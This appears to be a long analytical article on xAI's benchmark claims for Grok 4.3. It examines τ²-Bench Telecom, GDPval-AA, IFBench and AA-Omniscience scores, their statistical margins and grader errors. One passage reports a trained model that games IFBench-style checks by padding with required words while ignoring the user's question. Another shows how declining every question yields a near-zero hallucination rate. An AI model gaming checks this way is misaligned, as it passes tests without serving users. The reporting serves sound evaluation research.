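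Among models from early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, its o4-mini 42%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both scored close to zero on tasks with more than seven repair steps. Much of the difficulty came from having to work through a customer. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself, using a written summary of the problem, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher.

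For its own leaderboard, Artificial Analysis runs all 114 tasks three times, for a total of 342 conversations, and reports the average share that the model solves. Each task is therefore worth about 0.9 percentage points. Artificial Analysis stops a conversation after 100 steps. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, with reasoning switched off, plays the customer, whereas Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1.

### Was Grok 4.3 first?

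When Grok 4.3 launched, Artificial Analysis reported that it scored 98%, 5 points above Grok 4.20 0309 v2, the latest version of its predecessor, and "in line with GLM-5.1" from Z.AI. A score that rounds to 98% means Grok 4.3 failed six to eight of the 342 conversations.

| Model | Reported | Score | Failed conversations out of 342 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.AI) | Released January 2026 | 98.8% | 4 |
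| GLM-5 (Z.AI) | March 2026 | 98.2% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20, earlier version | March 2026 | 96.5% | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | April 2026 | about 93% | about 24 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 98% | 6 to 8 |
| JT-35B-Flash | November 2026 | 99.1% | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | November 2026 | 99.1% | 3 |

Grok 4.3's improvement looks smaller against the March scores, which Dudov reported for the news site Aigazine. It scored 5 points higher than the later version of Grok 4.20, but only about 1.5 points higher than the version in the March ranking.

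GLM-4.7-Flash is the clearest counterexample to xAI's claim. Z.AI released this small model on 19 January 2026, more than three months before Grok 4.3. Aigazine reported that it scored roughly 99% and beat every other system tested. Design for Online's *Z.ai*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis's data, gives 98.8%. Grok 4.3's score rounds to 98%, so it must be below 98.5%. GLM-5 was level with Grok 4.3 or ahead of it by one or two conversations.

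Dudov listed GLM-5 as the leader in March, although GLM-4.7-Flash had a higher score, probably because the chart behind the ranking showed only some models. xAI may have relied on a similar chart in May, when it wrote without qualification that Grok 4.3 topped the leaderboard, although it did not top the full list.

In June, xAI used a footnote to limit the claim to a comparison with "major frontier labs". If that group means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the footnote excludes Z.AI, which made every model known to have scored higher than Grok 4.3 in May. The narrower claim is plausible because the earlier version of Grok 4.20 was already ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March, and Grok 4.3 scored higher still. However, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 after the March ranking, so it doesn't show how Grok 4.3 compared with them.

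### Why the order at the top means little

The standard error of a 98% score on 114 tasks is √(0.98 × 0.02/114) = 0.013, or 1.3 points. Each task is run three times, which would reduce the error to 0.8 points if the attempts were independent. But a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so the true figure is between 0.8 and 1.3 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead must be about twice the standard error, or roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points, to be good evidence of a real difference.

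None of the models scoring 98% or more had such a lead. GLM-4.7-Flash and the later leaders were all less than 1.5 points ahead of Grok 4.3. These scores therefore don't show whether GLM-4.7-Flash or Grok 4.3 is better at customer support. Grok 4.3's 5-point improvement over Grok 4.20 0309 v2 is more convincing because it is about four times the standard error.

Scores on τ²-Bench Telecom had risen very quickly. In November 2025, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Artificial Analysis as saying that Kimi K2 Thinking had scored 93%, the highest result the firm had measured. Aigazine reported that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast matched that score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 90% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 87%. xAI's models were thus unusually good at this test well before Grok 4.3. In January 2026, GLM-4.7-Flash closed most of the remaining gap to 100%.

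By November 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* with 99.1%, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash. A model gets this score if its only failures are all three attempts at a single task, so a better model could gain less than one percentage point.

A high score also no longer implies that a model is strong in general. GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 30 on the version of the Intelligence Index on which Grok 4.3 scored 53, and it solved 22% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard. Sierra has published the telecom tasks and the program that generates them. A developer can produce more than 2,000 further tasks from the same faults and train a model on them without using the 114 in the test. Researchers had already generated training conversations of this kind for the original τ-bench. There is no evidence that xAI or Z.AI trained on such tasks, but the possibility makes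 it harder to tell a generally capable agent from one trained heavily on similar phone problems.

Scores differ much more between test conditions than between the top models. DataLearnerAI's *τ²-Bench*, a Chinese collection that takes most of its scores from the models' developers, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.25% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. All three scored below 96.5% in Artificial Analysis's tests. The difference is larger for older models. The collection lists both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 98%. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 15 points behind the leaders' 93% in November 2025, or 78%.

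| Model | DataLearnerAI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.3% | Below 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.25% | Below 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | Below 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 78% |

Besides writing their own instructions, developers can choose a different model to play the customer. Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3 as the customer in every test, but its ranking still depends partly on how well each model works with Qwen3. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that Grok 4.3 would do better than Claude or Gemini with a company's real customers.

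Reasoning effort also makes a large difference. Design for Online's *xAI* lists a Grok 4.3 entry with an Intelligence Index score of 31 and a τ²-Bench score of 65.8%. This is probably the model with reasoning switched off. If so, the 98% score does not apply to a company that turns reasoning off to answer its customers faster, and its agent would fail about one call in three.

### Faulty tasks and unreliable customers

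Mistakes in a test can make a perfect agent fail or let a bad one pass. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and two colleagues, 2026) examines four families of tool-calling tests for such mistakes. For τ²-Bench, experts read the complete records of 112 retail tasks attempted by the model Kimi K2.6 and disagreed with the official result on 11 (9.8%). Eight were failures that should have been passes, and three were passes that should have been failures.

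In one example, a customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked for the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test software searched the reply for 1628, a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything, and passed because the database was supposed to remain unchanged. The paper lists the flight example under retail instead of airline, so the paper's breakdown by subject may be unreliable.

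Vaghasiya and colleagues did not audit the telecom tasks, so their error rate does not carry over directly. Telecom grading checks only the final state of the phone and the account, and does not search the agent's reply for a number. Barres and colleagues also confirmed that doing nothing leaves the faults in place. If the best models fail only three of 342 conversations, mistakes in the test cannot be causing many unfair failures. Undeserved passes could still be more common, because a high score does not rule them out.

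The simulated customer is another source of error. Barres and colleagues had human reviewers read 50 telecom conversations, and the customer made mistakes in eight (16%). In three of the 50 (6%), the mistake made the task impossible. Customers made mistakes more often in the older airline and retail tasks, in 47% and 40% of conversations. The designers attribute the improvement to the phone's tools, which leave the customer less to invent.

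Several models have scored 98% or 99% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so simulated customers must make fewer than 6% of conversations there impossible to complete. At 6%, no model could score much above 94%. Artificial Analysis uses a different model as the customer. The 6% figure is also a rough estimate, since three cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 17%.

Simulated customers can also make the test too easy. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages and uses a version of the same Qwen3 model to simulate the customer, distinguishes customer mistakes that hinder the agent from those that help it succeed when it should not. For example, the customer may volunteer information that the agent was supposed to find out. An undeserved success would raise a model's leaderboard score and would not be detectable from the phone's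 final state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the simulated customers with people on 165 airline and retail tasks from the original τ-bench. The researchers kept the agent and the scoring the same to measure how differently people and simulated customers behaved. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that τ²-Bench does not explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice, which is present in most technical support.

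### GDPval-AA, a test of office work

GDPval-AA tests longer and more varied work. It is based on GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals from the industries it covers. The name refers to gross domestic product, because the tasks come from 44 occupations in nine industries that contribute substantially to the US economy. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Each requires a finished piece of work, such as a report, slides or a spreadsheet.

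Artificial Analysis runs the models with Stirrup, its own open-source software for agents. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains that a model can browse the web and run commands on an isolated computer that holds any files for the task. The model cannot ask the client questions, so it has to make reasonable assumptions where the instructions are unclear. In April, it had to submit its files within 100 turns.

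GDPval-AA scores models by comparing their work rather than checking it against a list of correct answers. A judge model compares two models' work on the same task, labelled only A and B, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Artificial Analysis repeats this for many pairs and calculates the ratings that best explain the results. Until June it used a single judge, first Gemini 3 Pro Preview and later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

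The ratings follow the Elo system, which chess players also use. If models A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is:

expected share for A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model that is 400 points ahead should win ten times for every loss. A tie counts as half a win.

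Grok 4.3 had a rating of 1500 at launch, 276 points less than GPT-5.5. Its expected share against GPT-5.5 was therefore:

1/(1 + 10^(276/400)) = 1/(1 + 4.90) = 0.17

The judge would be expected to prefer Grok 4.3's work about 17% of the time. The same formula gives its expected win rate against other models.

| Opponent | Rating | Date | Expected share for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | Early June 2026 | 10% |
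| GPT-5.5 | 1776 | 30 April 2026 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1753 | Late April 2026 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1633 | May 2026 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1554 | May 2026 | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | 1179 | 30 April 2026 | 86% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 887 | January 2026 | 97% |

Claude Opus 4.7's rating comes from Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark results, and the ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*. The shares are approximate because ratings can shift between dates. The shift seems to have been small in this period, since GPT-5.5 went from 1776 at the end of April to 1769 in early June.

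GLM-4.7-Flash scored slightly higher than Grok 4.3 on the phone support tasks in τ²-Bench Telecom, but on the office work in GDPval-AA, the judge would be expected to prefer Grok 4.3 almost every time. GDPval-AA still separates models that score within a point of each other on τ²-Bench Telecom.

### What the 321-point gain shows

Grok 4.3 gained 321 points over Grok 4.20 0309 v2, far too much to attribute to chance. At an expected share of 86%, the judge would choose the newer model's work in about six of seven comparisons. This is good evidence that xAI made progress on long tasks that require finding information, using software and producing files.

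Some of the gain may have come from doing more work on each task. Grok 4.3 produced more output than its predecessor across the Intelligence Index, and a model that works longer can check its figures or improve a document's layout. Customers who want better results may not mind, but this would be a different kind of progress from doing the same amount of work more skilfully.

Grok 4.3 also passed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had scored 4 points higher on the overall index. This is less impressive because office work was one of Gemini's weak areas. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a report on that model's release, gives its GDPval-AA score as 40%, behind GLM-5 at 45% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57%. The report does not explain these percentages, but they fit the conversion that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Briefcase, which turns Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of 1633 into (1633 − 500)/2000 = 57%.

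By the same conversion, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was rated about 1300, and Grok 4.3 would have won about three out of four comparisons against it. The match also supports the earlier estimate that GDPval-AA accounted for more than half of Grok 4.3's improvement on the index.

xAI never claimed first place on GDPval-AA, and the results would not have supported such a claim. Several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had higher ratings. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had led with 1442, as VentureBeat reported, so Grok 4.3 would have been first or close to it at the start of the year. By late April the leader was more than 300 points above GPT-5.2's January rating. Artificial Analysis adjusted the scale once in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

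The ratings are also purely relative. Two models can be 300 points apart even if both produce excellent work, or both produce work that a client would send back. Grok 4.3's expected share of 17% against GPT-5.5 therefore does not mean that it completed only 17% of the tasks properly. The share also doesn't show whether the judge noticed a wrong figure in a well-formatted spreadsheet. For a business, the cost of checking and correcting the work may matter more than which of two models a judge prefers.

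The two tests measure different uses of tools. On τ²-Bench Telecom, the model must choose among a company's own tools, follow its rules and deal with a customer. On GDPval-AA, it mostly runs commands and browses the web on its own. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, as GLM-4.7-Flash did. Grok 4.3 did well on both by the standards of April 2026, but only its τ²-Bench Telecom score was among the highest.

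### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

In June, Artificial Analysis replaced τ²-Bench Telecom and GDPval-AA in the Intelligence Index with harder tests. GDPval-AA v2, the new edition of the office test, has more judges, a higher turn limit, and a new scale on which human experts are rated 1000.

Grok 4.3's rating of 1500 on the old version of GDPval-AA isn't comparable with ratings on the new version, because Artificial Analysis changed both the test and the scale. GPT-5.5 was rated 1769 on the old version in early June and 1531 on the new one two weeks later.

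On the new scale, Grok 4.5 had a rating of 1543 in July and placed fourth, between Claude Opus 4.8 (1600) and GLM-5.2 (1513). Comparing each Grok model with GPT-5.5 gives a better idea of the progress than the 43-point gain over Grok 4.3's rating, which was on the old scale. Grok 4.3 had been 276 points behind GPT-5.5, whereas Grok 4.5 was 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5's June rating. That lead is not meaningful, since Claude Opus 4.8's rating moved by 38 points between June and July, but xAI had closed nearly the whole gap in a little over two months.

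Grok 4.6 followed in August with a rating of 1753. Only Claude Opus 5 rated clearly higher, and Artificial Analysis found no statistically significant difference between Grok 4.6 and either Claude Fable 5 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 took the same version of the test, so their ratings are comparable. Grok 4.6's 210-point lead implies that judges would prefer its work to Grok 4.5's about 77% of the time.

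These ratings also imply that the judges would usually prefer the models' work to that of human experts. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531, against 1000 for human experts, means the judges would be expected to prefer its work more than 95% of the time. But the judges are language models, and they may value different things from an experienced client. Artificial Analysis later stopped using human experts to fix the scale and set DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 instead, so ratings from the current version, v2.1, can't be compared with those from either earlier version.

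Sierra also made τ³-Bench Banking, the successor to τ²-Bench Telecom. The agent works for a financial company and has to search about 700 policy documents (roughly 195,000 tokens) for the rules that apply to a customer's case. It also has to discover some of the tools it needs, which appear only in those documents. The test software then checks the company's records, for example to see whether the agent opened a dispute or paid a provisional credit. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 97 tasks five times.

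Grok 4.5 scored highest in July with 33%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 31%. A score of 33% on 97 tasks has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so this first place was no more secure than Grok 4.3's had been. But this time both models failed about two thirds of the tasks, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

On 6 August, Artificial Analysis switched to corrected tasks and a corrected grading program. According to its announcement, the old program made errors in grading conversations where the agent ran into a problem and then recovered. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% on 12 August, so some of its 17.7-point gain over Grok 4.5's July score may come from the corrected grading. Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, a difference of about three attempts out of 485.

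## Instruction following: IFBench

IFBench tests whether a model's answers meet exact conditions, such as using a word five times or asking one question for every two statements. At launch, Grok 4.3 scored 81% on it, the same as its predecessor. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 was still first on Artificial Analysis's IFBench leaderboard, although xAI had stopped advertising this in June. Its lead was 0.4 points, far too small to rule out chance.

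### How the test works

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench because an older test, IFEval, had become too easy. IFEval has 25 kinds of constraint, including length limits and required keywords, and some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Many developers had trained their models on artificial examples of such constraints. Nvidia, for instance, trained Nemotron-4 on made-up instructions combined with constraints from IFEval's own list. A model could therefore score well because it had practised those 25 constraints, so a high score might be poor evidence of how it would handle a new one.

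IFBench has 58 new kinds of constraint. The researchers collected some from people who use language models and wrote others themselves, keeping only those that a short Python program could check. The constraints cover counting, ratios, word choice, sentence patterns, formatting and copying, along with one-off tasks such as listing African countries in reverse alphabetical order. In July 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

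Most prompts combine one or two constraints with a real user's question from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Pyatkin and colleagues used unreleased WildChat questions so that models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* shows several prompts with one model's answers. In one prompt, a user asks what the world's smartest man should do with his life in a corrupt society. The answer must use each of five words a specified number of times.

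| Word | Times required | Times in the answer | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kaleidoscope | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| nebula | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| whisper | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| labyrinth | 5 | 13 | No |
| paradox | 7 | 4 | No |

The model gets no credit for the three words it used correctly. With eight fewer labyrinths and three more paradoxes, it would have passed.

Another prompt asks for a mathematical proof with two statements for every question. The model failed because it wrote a long series of statements and only one question. The program checks only the types of sentence, so a wrong proof with six statements and three questions would have passed.

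The programs can also grade answers incorrectly. One prompt requires quotes nested at least three levels deep. The answer that Stanford AIMS Lab shows never goes deeper than two levels, but the program marked it correct. The program probably counted the apostrophes in "it's" and "one's" as quotation marks.

Artificial Analysis runs 294 prompts five times each, for 1,470 answers in total, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The score is the share of answers that meet every constraint in their prompt. The paper lists 300 prompts, and the model developer Liquid AI also runs 300, so scores from different testers may not cover the same prompts.

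Artificial Analysis uses the more lenient of the paper's two scoring modes. The program checks several versions of each answer, such as one without the first line, the last line, or the asterisks that mark bold text. An answer that opens with "Sure, here is your list:" therefore doesn't fail because of that line alone.

### Was Grok 4.3 first?

In its launch report, Artificial Analysis called Grok 4.3's score "leading" but wrote that the model "maintains" the 81% scored by the previous model, Grok 4.20 0309 v2. Any lead xAI had in May therefore predated Grok 4.3.

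The three highest scores below come from Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark* as of late November. The scores for two other settings come from LLMBase's *Grok 4.3 (high)* and *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)*, which reproduce Artificial Analysis's data.

| Entry | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, medium effort | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 0309, with reasoning | 82.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3, high effort | 81.3% |
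| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | 81% |
| Grok 4.3, reasoning off | 47.6% |

Grok 4.3 ranks first on IFBench only at medium effort. At high effort, which Artificial Analysis used for the model's headline scores, it ranks behind MiniMax-M3 and an older version of Grok 4.20.

With 294 prompts, the standard error of the top score is:

√(0.833 × 0.167/294) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

Running each prompt five times would reduce this to 1.0 point if the attempts were independent. As on τ²-Bench Telecom, they are not, so the true figure is somewhere in between. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead should be at least 2 to 4 points to be good evidence of a real difference. Grok 4.3 leads by 0.4 points, or about six answers out of 1,470.

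The 2-point gap between medium and high effort is a closer call. Both settings use the same model and the same prompts, so hard prompts should hurt both about equally. If effort made no difference at all, the gap would come only from luck in the individual answers, and its standard error would be at most:

√(2 × 0.823 × 0.177/1,470) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

Here 0.823 is the average of the two scores. The gap is 1.4 times this error, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The error could be smaller than 1.4 points, because luck matters less if the model consistently passes or fails the same prompts, but checking this would require per-prompt results. For now there is only weak evidence that Grok 4.3 follows instructions better when it thinks less.

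Luck is also a reason to distrust the highest of several similar scores. Even if Grok 4.3's three entries with reasoning were equally good, one would score highest by chance, and the leaderboard lists that one first.

Turning reasoning off has a much larger effect, lowering the score by almost 34 points, more than ten times the standard error. One likely explanation is that many of the constraints apply to the whole answer, such as its word count or balance of sentence types. Reasoning lets the model draft, count and correct before it replies. A company that turns reasoning off for faster replies should expect Grok 4.3 to miss about half of requests with constraints like these. LLMBase also lists 65.8% on τ²-Bench Telecom for this setting, which confirms that the low score on that test was measured with reasoning off.

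More surprisingly, Grok 4.3 was still at the top after seven months. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the Intelligence Index in June but says it still runs the test on new models. If so, far stronger models released since then, including Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, scored no higher than 82.9%. Their developers may have put less effort into this skill. The best models may also be near the highest possible score, since a faulty checking program can reject good answers as well as accept bad ones. Either way, xAI's models are among the best on IFBench, but their order at the top is uncertain.

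### What training on such constraints does

Pyatkin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to test how much a model improves when trained on constraints that a program can check.

1. A program adds up to five or six constraints to an ordinary request.
2. The model writes 16 different answers.
3. Checking programs score each answer by the constraints it meets.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that answers which scored better than the rest of their group become more likely.

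Training used the 25 constraints from IFEval and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. A typical training run took about a day on eight GPUs, so any major lab could afford many such runs.

The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last column is for a training variant that also rewards general quality.

| Test | Before training | After training | With a quality reward |
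|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The model also got better at following constraints it had not been trained on. Its IFBench score rose by 19 points, though the paper's introduction gives a slightly higher final score of 45.9. Scores rose most for constraints on word choice, from 7% to 48%, and least for counting, from 45% to 53%. After training, the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts, compared with fewer than one in ten on IFEval.

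Models trained with several constraints per prompt did better than those trained with one, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two. Training on a wider range of numbers in the constraints also helped. For example, a model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the wider range.

The training that brought this improvement also made the model worse, mainly at open-ended answers. Its score fell by 12 points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge the quality of answers. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, so that it judged only how well they dealt with the user's question. GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to the model from before the training. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points.

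In an extreme example from the paper, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and wants an answer of at least 972 words that includes "interview", "call", "physical" and a few other terms. The trained model keeps repeating the required words in bold and never answers the question. A program that checks only the constraints would accept this response.

To reduce this problem, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates the overall quality of each answer. If V is the reward for meeting the constraints and S is the quality rating, the final reward F is:

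F = V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7

F = V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower

F = V, if V is 0 or lower

An answer that meets the constraints now gets a higher reward if it is also good and a lower one if it is poor. This restored most of the lost quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5. The comparison is rough because the researchers stopped this run after 1,100 steps instead of their usual 2,000. Still, it suggests that developers may have to accept worse answers to get the highest possible IFBench score.

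A lab could get an IFBench lead like xAI's by training heavily on such constraints. There is no evidence that xAI did so, or that Grok 4.3's answers got worse as a result. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model may meet the constraints without neglecting the question. Reasoning may also help. Models trained to think before answering, starting from versions with no chat training, scored up to 10 points higher on IFBench than models that had already had chat training.

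### What IFBench leaves out

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of IFBench's conditions seem contrived, and that many of the conditions real users set are hard to verify. Few people need a paragraph in which every word has a prime number of letters, for example. Users do ask for a polite letter or a summary for a ten-year-old, but no short program can check whether a response meets those conditions.

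FollowBench, an older test, covers some of these cases. It has constraints on content, situation and style as well as format, and adds them one at a time to make the task harder. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it alongside IFBench for this wider coverage. A judge model has to grade the answers, and the paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The results are closer to what users want from a model, but the judge's mistakes also affect them.

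IFBench excludes conflicting instructions by design. Its prompts were checked by hand to avoid cases where a model could either answer the question or meet the constraint, but not both, such as a request for a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. IFBench therefore does not measure how well a model points out such a conflict or looks for a compromise, as a good assistant might.

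Conflicts can also arise when a company builds a product on Grok 4.3 and gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, because a customer may ask for something the prompt forbids. SysBench tests how well models follow system prompts. *VerIF* (2025) uses both SysBench and Multi-IF, which tests instructions given over several turns and in several languages.

Artificial Analysis uses only the single-turn version of IFBench. The paper also describes a version in which the model answers a question and then rewrites its answer to meet a constraint. A model that does well on one version won't necessarily do well on the other. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on single-turn prompts, and it scored 46% on single-turn IFBench, compared with 35% when they trained it on conversations instead. Training on a mixture of both gave the best results, with 55% on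 single turns and 73% on conversations.

A missed instruction can do more damage in agentic work than in a single answer because later steps can build on the error. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such errors can spread and grow, and proposes checking each step's output against its instruction before the agent continues.

AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis added to the Intelligence Index in September, includes a test of this kind. Models carry out 657 office tasks in simulated business software, with up to 50 turns for each. Every task has objectives to complete, and there are also guardrails, which are conditions the model must not break. A model that completes every objective but breaks one guardrail gets zero for the task.

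None of these tests separately measures how well a model judges what the user meant. GDPval-AA comes closer because some of its instructions are unclear, but its ratings combine this judgement with research, calculation and layout. On IFBench, a model that follows the literal wording passes even if the user would obviously have preferred something else.

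## Hallucination: AA-Omniscience

In June, xAI stopped claiming to lead in instruction following and began claiming first place on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Grok 4.3 had a low hallucination rate. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 25% wrongly and declined most of the rest. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher rates, but xAI's Grok 4.20 and a model from Cohere had lower ones. On the test's overall score, Grok 4.3 was fourth at best.

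### Questions a model may decline

Artificial Analysis built the test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unclear ones. For example, a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law could have had many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour related OpenAI models.

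The model has to answer from what it learned in training, without web search or other tools. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model's instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then puts each answer into one of four classes.

| Answer | Class |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
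| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

Some of the grading rules are strict. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, "1.5" counts as incorrect. An "I don't know" response that also names two possible people counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions the model declined. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

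accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis often publishes a non-hallucination rate instead, so a hallucination rate of 25% appears as 75%. The index runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and any other response scores zero.

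The measures can rank two models in opposite orders, as these invented figures show.

| | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 55% |
| Wrong | 20% | 25% |
| Declined | 50% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 20/70 = 29% | 25/45 = 56% |
| Index | 30 − 20 = 10 | 55 − 25 = 30 |

Model A has about half the hallucination rate of Model B, but it answers far fewer questions correctly and has a worse index score. Model B gives only slightly more wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is much higher mainly because it leaves fewer questions unanswered, which makes the rate's denominator smaller.

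A model can get a hallucination rate of 0% by declining every question. In mid-September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small cannot answer many expert-level questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

If a model has a probability q of being right, answering a question on the index earns it q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average. Declining earns 0, so the model should answer whenever q is above 50%. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point, which would make answering worthwhile whenever q is above one third.

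### What Grok 4.3 scored

At launch, Grok 4.3 had gained 8 points of accuracy over Grok 4.20 0309 v2 but lost 8 points on non-hallucination rate, so the older model still had the highest non-hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis placed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro next, in line with Grok 4.3. In July, Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.3 had 35% accuracy, a 25% hallucination rate and an index score of 18.

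Its predecessor, Grok 4.20 0309 v2, must therefore have had an accuracy of about 27% and a hallucination rate of 17%, which gives an index of about 15. On 6,000 questions, Grok 4.3 gave about 480 more right answers and 200 to 300 more wrong ones. This is a small improvement on the index, but a user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one might still prefer the older model.

Chance matters much less here than on the tests of tool calling and instruction following. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of Grok 4.3's accuracy is √(0.35 × 0.65/6,000), or 0.6 points. The standard error of its hallucination rate, which covers the about 3,900 questions it did not get right, is 0.7 points. Both 8-point changes are far larger than these standard errors.

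xAI had started from the opposite position. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 came first on accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, which means it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. Grok 4.3 got slightly fewer right, but it answered only about 16% wrongly. Its index was about 18 points higher because it declined far more often.

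Grok 4.3's lower accuracy may be due to its smaller size. Elon Musk said Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, about six times as many as Grok 4.3 probably has. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

The larger Grok 4.5 reversed this trend, with an accuracy of 52%, a hallucination rate of 54% and an index of 26. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 are a real example of the contrast between Models A and B. Artificial Analysis called this a common pattern, in which larger models have more knowledge but are also more confident in it.

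### Was xAI's claim true?

In its June announcement, xAI claimed first place on the benchmark and the lowest hallucination rate among frontier models, with the footnote about major frontier labs. AA-Omniscience has three rankings, and Grok 4.3 led none of them outright. The leaders below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as of 24 April, six days before the release.

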